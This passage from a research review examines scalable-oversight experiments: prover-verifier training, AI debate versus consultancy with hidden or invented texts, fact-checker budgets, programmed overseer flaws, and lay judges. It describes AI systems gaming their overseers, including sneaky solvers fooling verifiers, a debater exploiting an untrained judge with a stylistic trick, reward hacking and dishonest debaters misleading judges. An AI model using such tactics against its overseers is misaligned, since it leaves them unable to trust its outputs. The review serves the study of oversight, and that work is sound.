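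Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solver's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the solver now got many more problems right. It still got fewer right than the solver trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, shown in random order.

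People's accuracy on the sneaky solver's solutions fell over the rounds, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would have improved accuracy in later rounds, hiding part of the decline, but fatigue alone could have caused the decline.

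If solutions that fool a small verifier also tend to fool hurried people, and solutions that a small verifier can check are also easier for people to check, a developer could train against a cheap model and still benefit human overseers. Weak model judges make errors that a hurried person might make. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), for example, a judge accepted 1,550 as the answer to a word problem whose answer was 12,000.

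But the method depends on an answer key. The helpful solver earned a high reward only if its answer was correct, a safeguard that Wen and colleagues' main training runs lacked. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver for the verifier's score alone, much as ordinary training on human feedback rewards a model for a predicted rating. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the solver's answers were correct, then trained the verifier on the solver's mistakes. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but in the flawed pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. Without an answer key, a developer would have to rely on something like this weaker version, or hope that habits learned on solved problems carry over to unsolved ones.

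Kirchner and colleagues point out that their solver differs from their verifier in ability rather than in access to a hidden text. But the contractors who evaluated the solutions, like the hurried readers, mainly lacked time.

### More time and better incentives

Recent experiments have varied people's time or motivation but not the AI system, so they address only half of the missing comparison. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far participants in a pathology task moved toward an AI system's estimate. Their average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. This is the opposite of the earlier finding that people with less time to reconsider a decision usually relied on advice less, so time limits evidently do not always affect trust in the same way.

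People who rely on a model throughout a task can do worse than people without one, even when they have extra time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people evaluated sources better when they had enough time. Among participants with enough time, however, those who could use a language model continuously scored 34.0 percent on judging whether sources were trustworthy, compared with 44.3 percent for those without one.

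Paying people for accuracy also helps, within limits. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped admitting ignorance, and without a reward for accuracy they gave fewer correct answers than people who had no advice. When paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without access. A model in training would easily satisfy evaluators like these, because they rarely withhold a verdict they have no basis for.

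Another remedy changes when people give their ratings. *RLHS* (2025) trained a model on the feedback people would give in hindsight, after seeing simulated consequences of following its advice. In a human study, this model served users' interests better than one trained on ordinary feedback, and users also rated it higher in hindsight. Hindsight gives evaluators information they could not have gotten by spending more time reading the original answer.

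## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In the 2023 debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters read a QuALITY story in full. The judge, unlike those in the ninety-second studies, could not see the story and saw only the question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted.

The judge begins a session by stating how likely each answer seems. In 91 percent of debates, judges put the chances between 45 and 55 percent, since they had only the question to judge from. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge comments or asks questions and the debaters reply in turn, repeating until the judge ends the session. A debater may write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. Software highlights the quotations in yellow so the judge knows they are word for word. The judge sees the two speeches only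 after both are finished, because liars often took longer to write theirs.

The judge's score is

score = log₂ *p* − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. A judge who stops at 95 percent loses only 0.07 if right but 4.32 if wrong, so it pays to report honest beliefs. The deduction for continuing discourages judges from prolonging a debate until the debaters have revealed the whole story, which would close the gap.

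In the consultancy version, the adviser has twice the space per turn.

### People debating people

Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' ratings of the official answers that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5 percent. Debate recovered 0.80 of the gap between a floor of 50 percent and that estimate, and consultancy recovered 0.56.

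The ten-point difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The groups were also not fully comparable, because the team started the debates in February but did not develop the consultancy version until June, by which time some of the participants had changed.

Judges averaged −1.24 points in consultancy and −0.89 in debates. In consultancy, they would have scored better by saying 50 percent and stopping immediately. A judge who is right 74 percent of the time can still score that badly because confident mistakes lose so many points. At that accuracy, a judge who was always 95 percent confident would average −1.18 even without deductions for length.

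Michael and colleagues read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. In 52 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of particular quotations, or for quotations from parts of the story the advisers had not mentioned, but dishonest advisers still won 40 percent of the time. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage. In 46 percent of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to reply.

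Michael and colleagues expect that better debaters and more careful judges would prevent many of these mistakes. The two best judges, both from the research team, made no errors in 36 debates. But better debaters would also be better at lying, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether their dishonest debaters missed a winning strategy.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted was repetition. GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74 percent when it defended the right one.

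Michael and colleagues conclude that debate becomes more reliable as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy becomes less reliable as consultants do. They base this on judges being more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, and less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. But neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

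### Persuasive models and accurate judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested the effect of skill more directly by making models more or less persuasive. For the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that could not see the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether one model argued or two.

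The 21 human judges were selected from 30 people for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. On 47 questions, they were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy, the same ten-point difference as in the earlier study. The evidence for the difference was stronger this time, at least when judges only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001). Letting judges question the models did not make debate more accurate, and its advantage over consultancy was then barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Judges without any help got 60 percent right.

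GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge. It scored 48 percent without help, 54 percent with consultancy and 76 percent with debate. The judge and debaters were the same model, so the only gap between them was access to the story.

Khan and colleagues cite 89 percent accuracy on hard questions for people who can read the text, a figure reported by Pang and colleagues. With that ceiling, debate recovered 28 of the 29 points between unaided judges and readers, or 0.97 of the gap. But Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher, because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. If the ceiling is 100 percent, debate recovered 0.70 of the gap. The floor, which is the accuracy of unaided judges, is also uncertain because those judges answered a separate batch of 24 questions.

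Khan and colleagues studied persuasiveness by holding a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with varying amounts of help in choosing or revising their arguments. They rated the debaters like chess players, based on how often each convinced a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which required no answer key. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same model then debated each other, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive models.

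With consultants, by contrast, picking the most convincing of many arguments helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so their arguments for wrong answers have more room to improve.

If the result for debate held generally, a developer could train models to win debates on questions nobody can answer and expect more accurate verdicts. Evidence from human judges is more limited. In a separate experiment, people reached fewer correct verdicts with two lower-rated models than they had with GPT-4 debaters, but they were about equally accurate with each of the two, even though model judges had rated them far apart. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the relation between debating skill and judge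 accuracy as ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4.

### Reinforcement learning on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues selected arguments but did not train the debaters. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to train debaters, using versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and received a larger reward the more strongly the judge preferred its answer to its opponent's. At the same time, Anthropic trained the judge on 1,586 questions to pick the correct answer from the arguments, and tested it on 500 others.

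The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent even after training. Training made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The improvement therefore came mainly from training the judge, which requires known answers. Training the judge also neutralized a stylistic trick that the debater had found in initial experiments with an untrained judge. The debater would open its case for the wrong answer by conceding that the other answer might look correct "at first glance".

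A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the trend that Anthropic had not seen. Its debaters were copies of a small Llama model, and its judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model trained beforehand on people's verdicts. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, and the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted. Training consultants to convince the same judge did not improve its accuracy in this way. Research has since moved on to tasks without a hidden text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes training on mathematics with a model as judge. A single model trained to please the judge soon became less accurate, but debate training could prevent this.

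### What a verified quotation proves

In all of these experiments, the judge can be certain of a few facts about the story. Khan and colleagues used software that searches the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. They instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. A judge can use these labels without understanding the subject.

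Quotations help the honest side more. A liar can quote selectively but can't invent a passage, while an honest debater can often find one that settles the question. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because dishonest models could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher when the judge saw only the quotations than when it saw the arguments as well, so the arguments, on balance, helped the dishonest side.

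In the ninety-second studies, too, quotations helped but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because human readers find them more natural, but of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on the quotations.

An exact match proves only that the words are in the story. One of Radhakrishnan's sample debates is about whether a character named Dan took his companion Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison. Three verified quotations support the factory, including one in which Dan finds a listing for "Time, Incorporated" and one in which Blote admires an "assembly area". The correct answer is the prison. The best evidence for it is a passage in which Dan sees a barred door and thinks that this is where people "do time", but the software marked that passage as unverified. The check could reject a quotation for a harmless copying error. A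 judge who followed the instructions would have good reason to choose the factory.

Khan and colleagues say their result depends on verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a whole alternative story and the judge could not detect it. They expect other subjects to need different evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also warn that a model may have learned things in training that no source states in a form it can cite. Michael and colleagues raise a similar concern about an expert's intuition, which may rest on thousands of examples and have no short justification. Carro and colleagues relay an objection by Kenton and colleagues that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how fully these experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

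### A low floor by design

The experiments compare as follows:

| Debaters and judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Claude 2, judged by a trained Claude 2 | 67.0% | not reported | 77.7% | not reported |

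Unaided judges see none of the story. In the debates between people, the judge saw an average of 3.5 percent of it, or nearly 1,000 characters, chosen by two debaters who had read all of it. Almost any sensible selection of excerpts should help a judge more than no text, so the improvement over unaided judges combines the effect of the excerpts with the effect of the debate. To separate the two, experimenters would have to give unaided judges the same quotations without the arguments. The quotation test by Khan and colleagues comes closest to this, and the judge in that test did better without the arguments.

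*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a similar conclusion from the literature. Debate helps less when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. An overseer who only had trouble finding the relevant passages could get much the same help from a good search tool.

The floor also depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only science fiction, so that judges could not draw on knowledge of the world. Radhakrishnan also included questions about magazine articles, such as one on how a president might conceal an affair, where common sense helps more. This may be one reason the judge without arguments reached 67 percent. Because that floor is so high, the ten or eleven points that debate added in Radhakrishnan's study are not directly comparable with the 28 points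 it added for both kinds of judge in the study by Khan and colleagues.

A low baseline does not explain everything, though. Judges who could not read the story were right 84 to 88 percent of the time after a debate, while the hurried judges, who had the story and the quotations, were right 73 percent of the time on their hardest questions. The two groups answered different questions, and the judges without the story had more practice and time. Still, people evidently can reach accurate verdicts from a small part of a text when they have to study what the debaters give them.

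### An adviser who must lie half the time

Consultants may also quote the story, so consultancy is a fairer comparison than no help at all. In the study with human debaters, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8 percent on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But it says the finding that debate works better applies only when consultants defend the wrong answer half the time.

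Few people would keep consulting an adviser that was wrong so often. Michael and colleagues describe their version as a worst case of training on human feedback, and they acknowledge that a model trained in that way may be right more than half the time. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges were right about 60 percent of the time when a human consultant was lying. An overall accuracy of 74 percent then implies about 88 percent when the consultant was honest, assuming equal numbers of each. If consultants were right with probability *h* and judges treated them no differently, then

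accuracy in consultancy = 0.88 × *h* + 0.60 × (1 − *h*)

This matches debate's 84 percent when *h* is about 0.86. With a consultant who was right 90 percent of the time, judges would be right 85 percent of the time, while a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 90 percent of the time. Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Developers worry most about models that are wrong often or on purpose, and the even split is closer to that case than to ordinary use.

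Consultancy is also at a disadvantage because the judge hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* measured the effect by adding two arrangements between single consultancy and debate. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68 percent of the time. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 percent. Showing the judge both consultants' arguments together raised it to 75 percent. A full debate, in which each side could answer the other, raised it to 77 percent.

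Hearing both sides thus accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. Refutation, which Irving and colleagues considered the main reason debate should work, adds at most two. Either the small debaters were bad at refuting each other, or the judge gained little from their attempts. Khan and colleagues also found that additional rounds did not make GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge. When the answer depends on a few passages, each side can quote its best ones in its first speech, and there may be little left to refute.

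### Failures without a hidden story

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without hiding any information from the judge. GPT-4 served as both debater and judge on ten standard tests, and on nine of them debate did worse than the best simpler method, such as having the model reason step by step. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They also had Claude 2, a weaker model, judge GPT-4 debaters, but it did no better than when it answered alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

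They blamed the models more than the method. A judge with the same information as the debaters can disregard the debate, and a weak judge may be unable to follow it. Models trained to be honest also tended to concede when defending a wrong answer, especially in subjects where a convincing false proof is hard to write. These concessions raise the judge's accuracy without testing whether debate can expose a determined liar. A long story contains quotations that seem to support either answer, so models conceded less often. Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly for this reason.

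The positive results therefore come from a task chosen after others had failed. A commenter on an online forum liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the findings. The commenter called hidden-text debate a narrow setting because it seems to assume that AI systems and their judges are equally smart and differ only in what they know. The commenter suggested that a more natural test would use physics questions and a notably weaker judge, and would compare debate with the judge working alone.

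Valentine, one of Khan's coauthors, agreed that the setting was narrow and promised to revise the abstract, which now names QuALITY. But Valentine defended hiding the text as a good choice for the models of the time. Only judges at about the level of GPT-4 could assess debates usefully. Even with a hidden story, debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5. A judge at GPT-4's level was nearly as capable as the best available debaters, so hiding the text was the practical way to create a large gap between judge and debaters.

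Valentine did not consider the earlier failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on the work and had not trained any models. He proposed that once GPT-5 was available, researchers should run debates with a GPT-4 judge and no hidden information. He would count it against debate if the debates did not improve the judge's accuracy on tasks where GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4. Models have since surpassed GPT-5, so researchers no longer have to hide a text to create a large gap between a competent judge and a stronger debater.

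## Invented worlds and rationed fact-checks

Hiding a story from a judge creates a gap only if the judge doesn't already know the story. The QuALITY texts are free online, so a model judge may have read them in training. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a test that lost its value this way. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was designed so that models would need the reference text to answer its questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, now scores over 26 percent without seeing any documents, on a measure of how much its answers overlap with the correct ones.

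An experimenter can avoid this problem by inventing the source. Gu and colleagues took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two matching sets of documents, one with real names and one with invented names. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and because Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets shows how much it relies on remembered facts. Models did better with the real names even when they could consult the documents.

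New names remove only the knowledge attached to the old ones. A judge who has never heard of a country still knows that hospitals have doctors and that losing revenue is usually bad for a government.

An invented source also makes it easy to ration the judge's access. The experimenter can give the judge none of the text, a few facts from it or all of it, and the judge cannot find more elsewhere. When a secret is instead trained into a model's weights, there is no such text to hand out.

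### Three continents and a fact-checker

Maiorino's *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* describes experiments from 2026 that rationed access to invented worlds. The experiments began with a collaborator's pilot, for which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents. The collaborator then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The questions required combining several facts and left some room for doubt. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer was that it strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron while the Confederacy lost toll revenue.

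Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters, saw only the transcript. Before deciding, it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a claim from the debate. The fact-checker was supposed to reply "yes", "no" if the text contradicted the claim, or "not addressed". Each question was the subject of three debates, which made 318 debates per setting. The dishonest side won this often:

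| Judge | No fact-checks | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The larger judge was also tested with a budget of 20 fact-checks and made no mistakes, but on only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 5 percent would judge 39 independent debates without a mistake about one time in seven.

A judge that weighed every reply correctly would not do worse on average with more fact-checks, because it could ignore the useless ones. To find out why these judges did worse, the collaborator read debates that the judges had decided correctly without fact-checks and wrongly with them. In about 60 percent of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty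 in iron "without dispute". The text reports the payment but doesn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker answered "no", which undermined the honest side.

The smaller judge more often picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater to check. When the fact-checker confirmed the claim, the judge mistook this for support for the whole argument. This mistake accounted for about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new errors. In the blockade debate, for instance, the dishonest debater stresses that the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes. A judge who confirmed this would still not know which economy had gained.

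An audit found that the software had recorded every "not addressed" as "no" and had garbled nearly all of the judges' questions. The fact-checker may therefore have answered the question about the Directorate correctly, or may never have received it in readable form. Maiorino and the collaborator retracted their conclusions about the causes and repeated the work.

### A smaller effect after the repairs

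The rise in the judges' error rate shrank by about half once the software worked, and shrank again with stronger models:

| Experiment | Rise in error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with the faults | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Same debates, software repaired | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates, two fact-checks | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| Those debates judged by Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.3 70B, one fact-check | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
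| Newer, stronger models and new worlds, one fact-check | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

The repaired runs suggest that the form of the exchange caused some of the harm. Extra turns that contained no information raised the error rate by 1.6 points. When the researchers gave the same questions and replies to a fresh copy of the judge in a neutral table, much of the harm disappeared. Perhaps a judge that has chosen a question becomes committed to the line of thought behind it. The apparent recovery with larger budgets did not reappear when the researchers rejudged the pilot's debates.

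Each judge was supposed to see every new debate twice, with the positions of the two answers swapped, but the software never swapped them. A later analysis that gave both positions equal weight estimated the rise at 4.6 points, but it could not recover the missing judgments.

In the final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued for the correct answer and Claude Fable 5.1 for a wrong one in one debate on each of 1,070 questions. Seven models judged every debate. They were wrong 4.34 percent of the time without fact-checks, 5.11 percent with one, and 4.29 percent with six.

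Even the small rise with one fact-check is uncertain. A filter was meant to stop judges from asking the fact-checker directly for the answer, but about a tenth of the questions it let through broke or may have broken that rule. Maiorino calculates that the rise would no longer be established if such questions had changed the verdict in about 0.25 percent of sessions, and calls the rise suggestive rather than settled.

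### Why ignorance was hardly a handicap

In the pilot, the larger judge was wrong in only 6 of 318 debates (1.9 percent) about a world it knew nothing about. The faulty fact-checker could not have affected this result, because the judges in those debates asked it nothing. In Khan and colleagues' debates over hidden stories, by comparison, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was wrong 24 percent of the time. Hiding the facts evidently did not make the pilot's task hard.

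The exact figure is less certain than it would be with 318 independent debates, because the pilot held three debates on each question. A question's difficulty affects all three of its debates, so the six losses could come from only two questions. If the three debates on a question always had the same result, the pilot would provide only as much evidence as 106 independent debates, and its margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide.

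The blockade debate suggests how a judge could find the truth without the text. The honest debater says that the Compact's iron output eventually exceeded its earlier bronze output and that the Confederacy lost 60 percent of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater calls the comparison of outputs "misleading" and the lost revenue "a temporary setback", but it doesn't deny either claim. Since both sides accept the main facts, the judge needs only common sense to see which side those facts support. If the dishonest debater had denied the claims or invented figures, a judge without fact-checks would have had no way to settle the matter.

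The prepared answers may also have contained clues. The correct answer on the blockade has 48 words and includes a date and a percentage, while the wrong one has 29 words and no figures. If the other answers follow this pattern, a judge could often find the correct one by picking the more specific, without understanding either. Flaws in machine-written answers can produce large false effects. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a wrong setting cut one model's made-up answers to a few words, which produced a robust but spurious difference of 32 points.

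The pilot's debaters also knew their opponent's case in advance. In the blockade debate, the honest side speaks first and rebuts an argument the other side has not yet made. The new debates removed this advantage, but the questions were easy for stronger models as well. Before the final experiment, Maiorino planned to stop if judges without fact-checks erred on less than 10 percent of questions, and their error rate was below that. Two rounds of harder questions did not help, because the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording. The researchers went ahead only after changing the design to pit a stronger liar against a weaker honest debater.

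A blind test, in which judges see the question and both answers but no arguments, could have exposed the clues. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used a similar check in *FictionalQA*. They generated documents about invented events, then had a model answer each question with and without the document. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that the model could not answer without it. The comparison also mattered in Elasky and Nakasako's tests on coding and reasoning, where judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as those who read debates.

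In the final experiment, judges who read the description of the world, without any debate, were right 99.41 percent of the time, compared with 95.66 percent for judges who had only the debate. The experiment did not measure how often judges were right when they saw only the answers, so the share of the gap that debate recovered is uncertain. It would be 92 percent if those judges could only guess, 60 percent if they were right 90 percent of the time, and zero if they were right 95.66 percent of the time.

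Judges who had both the description and the debate were wrong 2.41 percent of the time, about four times as often as judges who had only the description. The arguments therefore misled some judges who had the full description.

The judge's ability mattered more than its access to facts. In the pilot, replacing the larger judge with the smaller one added about 17 points to the error rate without fact-checks, while no fact-check budget added more than 7.5 points. In the final experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 21 percent of the time without fact-checks and made more than two thirds of all errors. The other six judges had error rates between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. The experimenters intended to vary what the judge knew, but most of the difference in error rates came from how well it could follow an argument.

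### Who chooses what to check

The size of the gap depends on which questions the judge can get fact-checked as well as how many, because some questions are far more useful than others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgment as a source that answers yes-or-no questions, and lets both the debaters and the judge consult it. The debaters can then work out which question would settle their dispute. In the pilot, only the judge could consult the fact-checker, and it had to find the decisive question on its own.

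*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* measures how much a judge's accuracy depends on which parts of an image it sees, using a new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. The judge sees 4 of the image's 36 cells. With random cells, it correctly identifies 60.6 percent of handwritten digits, nearly 39 points below the 99.2 percent achieved by a classifier that sees the whole image. When a helpful agent that sees the whole image picks the four cells, the judge matches the classifier's 99.2 percent.

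An agent can also pick cells to mislead. Against a judge trained only on random cells, a consultant that searched harder for convincing cells defended wrong answers more often, while debate held steady. Training the judge on the cells that agents actually chose raised its accuracy on digits to 95.8 percent with a consultant, and debate was no longer better. Much of the judge's weakness came from treating selected evidence as if it were random. The language models in the fictional-worlds experiments had no comparable practice in choosing fact-checks or interpreting the replies.

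### Judges with programmed flaws

Maiorino needed several rounds of experiments to narrow down why the judges went wrong, and part of the cause is still uncertain. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by programming the flaws into the judge. The task is a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out certain words. This version has six good words and four bad ones. The guesser is a fixed program that picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words picked before that.

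A small language model learns to give clues, and the overseer that rewards it is a short program. A sound overseer finds the bad word most similar to the clue and counts the good words that are more similar still. The experimenters then introduce one of three flaws:

- A lazy overseer skips two of the good words, so it may underrate a clue.
- A negligent overseer skips two of the bad words and may miss the one that ends the game.
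- A biased overseer looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad ones.

Two procedures can help. In consultancy, the model lists the good words its clue is aimed at, so the overseer does not have to search for them. In the critique procedure, another model also points out bad words that the guesser would pick before one of those targets, and the overseer only checks these objections. To test each procedure severely, the experimenters added a reward for outputs that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a sound one would. With this incentive to cheat, the trained models achieved these average true scores:

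| Overseer | No help | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Lazy | 2.71 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Without help, the negligent overseer believed the clues were worth 4.00 words, more than twice their real value. Critiques removed the effect of negligence, and the overseer made only about a quarter as many comparisons per clue as a sound overseer working alone.

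Exact control lets the experimenters trace each failure to a single flaw and explain why a procedure fixes it. It also shows how an accuracy score can mislead. The incentive to cheat raised the unaided lazy overseer's accuracy from 49 to 66 percent, but only because the clues got worse and now fit its low estimates.

By design, each procedure either removes a flaw entirely or leaves it in place. An overseer that no longer has to go through the bad words can't skip any, so its training run is identical to that of a sound overseer. The programmed overseer is careless only where the code makes it careless, so the experiment cannot show whether a person who skims a legal draft would also skim a critique of it.

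Critics in this game also have little power to mislead. A commenter pointed out that the strongest objection names the same bad word that determines the true score, so an objection can never be too persuasive. In real debates, a critic may raise a hard-to-refute objection to a correct argument. The developer replied that the biased overseer covers this case. But that overseer's bias makes bad words seem less similar to the clue, so the overseer mostly dismisses valid objections rather than accepting false ones.

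Neither procedure corrects the bias itself, because the overseer still makes the final comparison. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies such errors as a weak point of debate. The Codenames developers suggest that several overseers might correct one another if their biases differ, but do not expect this to work if people share a bias.

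## Lay people judging specialist scientific claims

Experimenters can create a capability gap by choosing judges who do not know a field and asking them about it, rather than by hiding a text, setting a time limit or programming a flaw. This expertise gap resembles ordinary life more than a hidden text does, since patients, jurors and managers often rely on specialists whose work they can't check. It is also harder to control, because the judges may know more than expected or hold false beliefs about the subject, whereas an experimenter who hides a text knows what the judge is missing.

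Carro and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind in 2026, with 507 participants in all. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, with ten pairs on each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules, nuclear fusion, exoplanets and very fast supercomputers.

Each topic also has a pair of general statements. For supersonic aircraft, one is that somebody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and the other is that nobody has. One of the specific pairs is about American policy in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. In the false one, the government paid for exploratory research, then decided that supersonic passenger flight was not viable. Somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false one.

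The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and were told not to consult outside sources. Each person first chose between the general statements, which let the researchers balance how many people held true and false general beliefs. The person then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After that, they judged either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a consultancy session with one copy, lasting three rounds with at most 100 words per turn. Finally, they chose again and rated their confidence again. Nobody judged more than one session, so practice could not affect the results.

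| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 judges | 4 judges |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 judges | 18 judges |

The gain from debate was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). Judges in consultancy changed their minds more often, but about equally in both directions. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 for judges in debate.

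After a debate, confident verdicts were more often right. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with people who read a debate before a group discussion, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those held with a confidence of at least 75. The researchers also sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority vote. The majority was right in 62.5 percent of the 72 groups, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3 percent. Discussing the question made people more confident but no more accurate.

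Debate had mixed results for model judges, most of which already knew the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### Whether the judges beat guessing

If 92 judges guessed between two statements, they would average 46 right answers. The 92 judges in the debate group started with 38 right answers and ended with 53. Guessing would produce a total at least seven above or below 46 about one time in six, and the 95 percent interval for the group's final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 percent. The significant result therefore shows that the judges improved on their first answers, but not that they ended up better than chance.

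The low starting point was probably bad luck, since the other four groups, with questions from the same set, began between 50.5 and 52.0 percent. An extreme result that is partly due to luck is usually followed by a less extreme one because the luck does not repeat, an effect called regression to the mean. If a group has guessed unusually badly and some of its members guess again, its accuracy will tend to rise toward 50 percent even if the debates they read were meaningless.

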